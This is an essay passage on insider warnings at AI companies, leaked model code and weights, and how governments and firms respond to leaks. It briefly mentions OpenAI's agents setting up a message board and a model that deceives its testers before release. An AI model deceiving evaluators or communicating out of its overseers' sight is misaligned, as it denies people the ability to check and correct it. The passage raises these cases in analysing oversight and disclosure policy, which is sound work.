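Insiders then disclosed warnings that the victims could not have known about. The Straits Times reports that executives told the two employees who had warned them about security that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Ignoring a warning about an attack puts a company in a different legal and moral position from failing to foresee one, and only insiders could show which OpenAI had done.

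Victims also report only after they have suffered harm and noticed it. When OpenAI's agents set up their message board in May, no outsider had been hurt, so only OpenAI's staff could have reported the problem. The same is true of a model that deceives its testers before release. If the two employees had sent their warnings to an authority with the power to inspect OpenAI's security, that authority might have acted before July, though this is a guess. Insiders have the most to add about near misses, unreleased models and what managers knew.

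### Responses to leaked code

Officials and companies have reacted differently to leaks of code or weights. In June 2023, three months after the LLaMA leak, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to complain that Meta had released the model with too few protections and should have expected it to spread. They noted that LLaMA would write a scam message asking for money while posing as the recipient's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks and what it was doing about misuse.

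The leak clearly prompted the letter, but the letter had little visible effect. Meta released Llama 2 the following month under a more permissive licence. It had trained the chat version to refuse harmful requests. The senators may have encouraged this, but Meta also wanted businesses to use the model, which was reason enough.

The senators asked about Meta's control over its model because the leak had revealed no hidden misconduct. After Meta's chatbot policy leaked two years later, Hawley asked who had approved it. Companies have also focused on control when their code leaked, sending takedown notices and, at Twitter, trying to identify the leaker. The exception is Yandex, which apologised for practices that readers found in its code. Leaked code can therefore lead to reform if it contains wrongdoing that ordinary people understand. The comparison is rough because nobody who leaked code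 or weights from these companies is known to have included a safety warning.

### Whether leaks bring more secrecy

Governments have responded to leaks of their own secrets by tightening security. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an American army analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks. The following year President Obama ordered agencies that handle classified information to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. After Edward Snowden revealed the National Security Agency's mass surveillance in 2013, the agency began requiring two people to approve some actions by its system administrators. Snowden's disclosures also led Congress to end the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records in 2015.

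The evidence that disclosure changes policy is weaker for AI. In September 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licences for developers of powerful models and limits on exporting the models to China and other rivals. The LLaMA leak plausibly influenced them, but their plan covered many other concerns. Later measures to protect model weights, such as the January 2025 export rule, since abandoned, responded more to fear of foreign spies than to anything an employee had done.

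An insider who published a frontier model as a warning would give legislators a vivid reason to treat safety researchers as a security risk, and would give companies an excuse to show fewer people their test results. But the law can guard models and still let staff raise concerns, and California's SB 53 has rules for both.
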